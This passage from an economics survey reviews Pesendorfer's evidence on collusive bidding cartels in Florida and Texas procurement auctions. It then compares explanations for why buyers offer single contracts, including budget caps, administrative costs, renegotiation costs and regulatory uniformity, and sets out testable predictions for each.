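Pesendorfer measured how far the log odds of each firm's share moved around the firm's own average. The standard deviation was 0.81 in Florida and 0.28 in Texas, and for shares of revenue it was 1.75 and 0.30. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. Texas members also swapped contracts almost one for one. In 1985, for example, one firm gained four contracts and lost three.

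Pesendorfer then checked other explanations. Regional monopolies could have kept shares stable in Texas, but the average Texas county had 5.8 bidders, and about four of them won at least one contract there. Changes in the number of contracts didn't explain the swings in shares in Florida, and he found no significant correlation between a firm's wins in different Florida counties.

Side payments probably don't fully explain the variation in Florida, however. If a firm won 12% of 240 contracts on average, and its chances on each were independent, the standard deviation on Pesendorfer's measure would be about 0.2, a quarter of Florida's. He found signs that costs were correlated within some counties, which would make a firm's wins come in clusters.

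The bids suggest that neither cartel picked its bidder at random. After adjusting for differences between contracts, Pesendorfer found that the cartels' lowest bids tended to be below those of outsiders. Random selection would produce no such difference if cartel members and outsiders had the same costs. But the members may have had lower costs, and the test can't rule this out.

Pesendorfer advises a buyer that suspects collusion to combine many small contracts into one. A ring without side payments then has to pool its members and makes less profit, and each member has more to gain from breaking the agreement.

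### Telling the explanations apart

A buyer may offer a single contract for reasons other than a shortage of money. Abito attributes the rarity of optimal menus to the information, auditing and analysis they require, and to the political risk of trying an untested scheme. Brown and Sappington's result fits this explanation, because if a menu adds almost nothing, even a small administrative cost is enough to rule it out.

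*Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001) starts from private construction projects, where the buyer has to pay for a detailed design and renegotiation is expensive. Bajari and Tadelis show that buyers should prefer cost-plus contracts, which reimburse the builder's costs, for more complex projects. *The cost of contract renegotiation* (Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort, 2013) studies the cost of renegotiation in the local public sector.

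Simple contracts can also be optimal for buyers and sellers who face none of these costs. Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, considers a buyer who doesn't know how burdensome the supplier finds effort. The buyer then minimises the highest possible expected payment by letting the supplier choose between a fixed price and cost reimbursement. Sandmann (2023), in *When Are Single-Contract Menus Profit-Maximizing?*, shows that a seller who could offer several contracts may earn most by offering only one, if the surplus from extra quality tapers off faster for buyers with higher valuations.

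Regulators may also want uniform prices for their own sake. Armstrong and Sappington note that regulators often restrict a firm's pricing to protect social goals such as universal service. They show that if a firm has known, constant marginal costs and no fixed cost, the regulator should set prices equal to those marginal costs, no matter how much better the firm knows demand than the regulator does.

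These explanations lead to different patterns in the data.

| Reason for a single contract or price | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Budget cap | The largest payment equals the cap and moves with it, and the most efficient suppliers receive it |
| Administrative cost | Few contracts even when payments are well below any limit, and more choice where more money is at stake |
| Costly design and renegotiation | Fixed prices for simple projects and reimbursement for complex ones |
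| Legal uniformity | The same price despite known differences in cost, until the law changes |
| Collusion without side payments | Identical bids or steady shares among members of the ring |

A researcher can't identify a budget cap from the number of contracts alone. In Immorlica and colleagues' main model, where the buyer has no other use for the money, a larger fund would leave the pooled range unchanged but raise the payment and the size of the order, so the researcher should also look at those.

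Of the studies above, Pesendorfer's comes closest to isolating the effect of a limit on payments. It compares the same product and auction format in two states, has legal evidence on side payments, and tests several other explanations. But the cartels chose their own methods, and a cartel with many contracts has less need for side payments, which can attract prosecutors.

For regulation and procurement, a stronger test would follow the same buyer before and after a change in its budget or its legal power to pay. The researcher would also need to know the suppliers' innate costs, to check whether the pooled firms are the low-cost ones under a budget cap and the high-cost ones under a price cap, as the theory predicts. Abito's use of rate cases shows one way to estimate these costs from accounting data.
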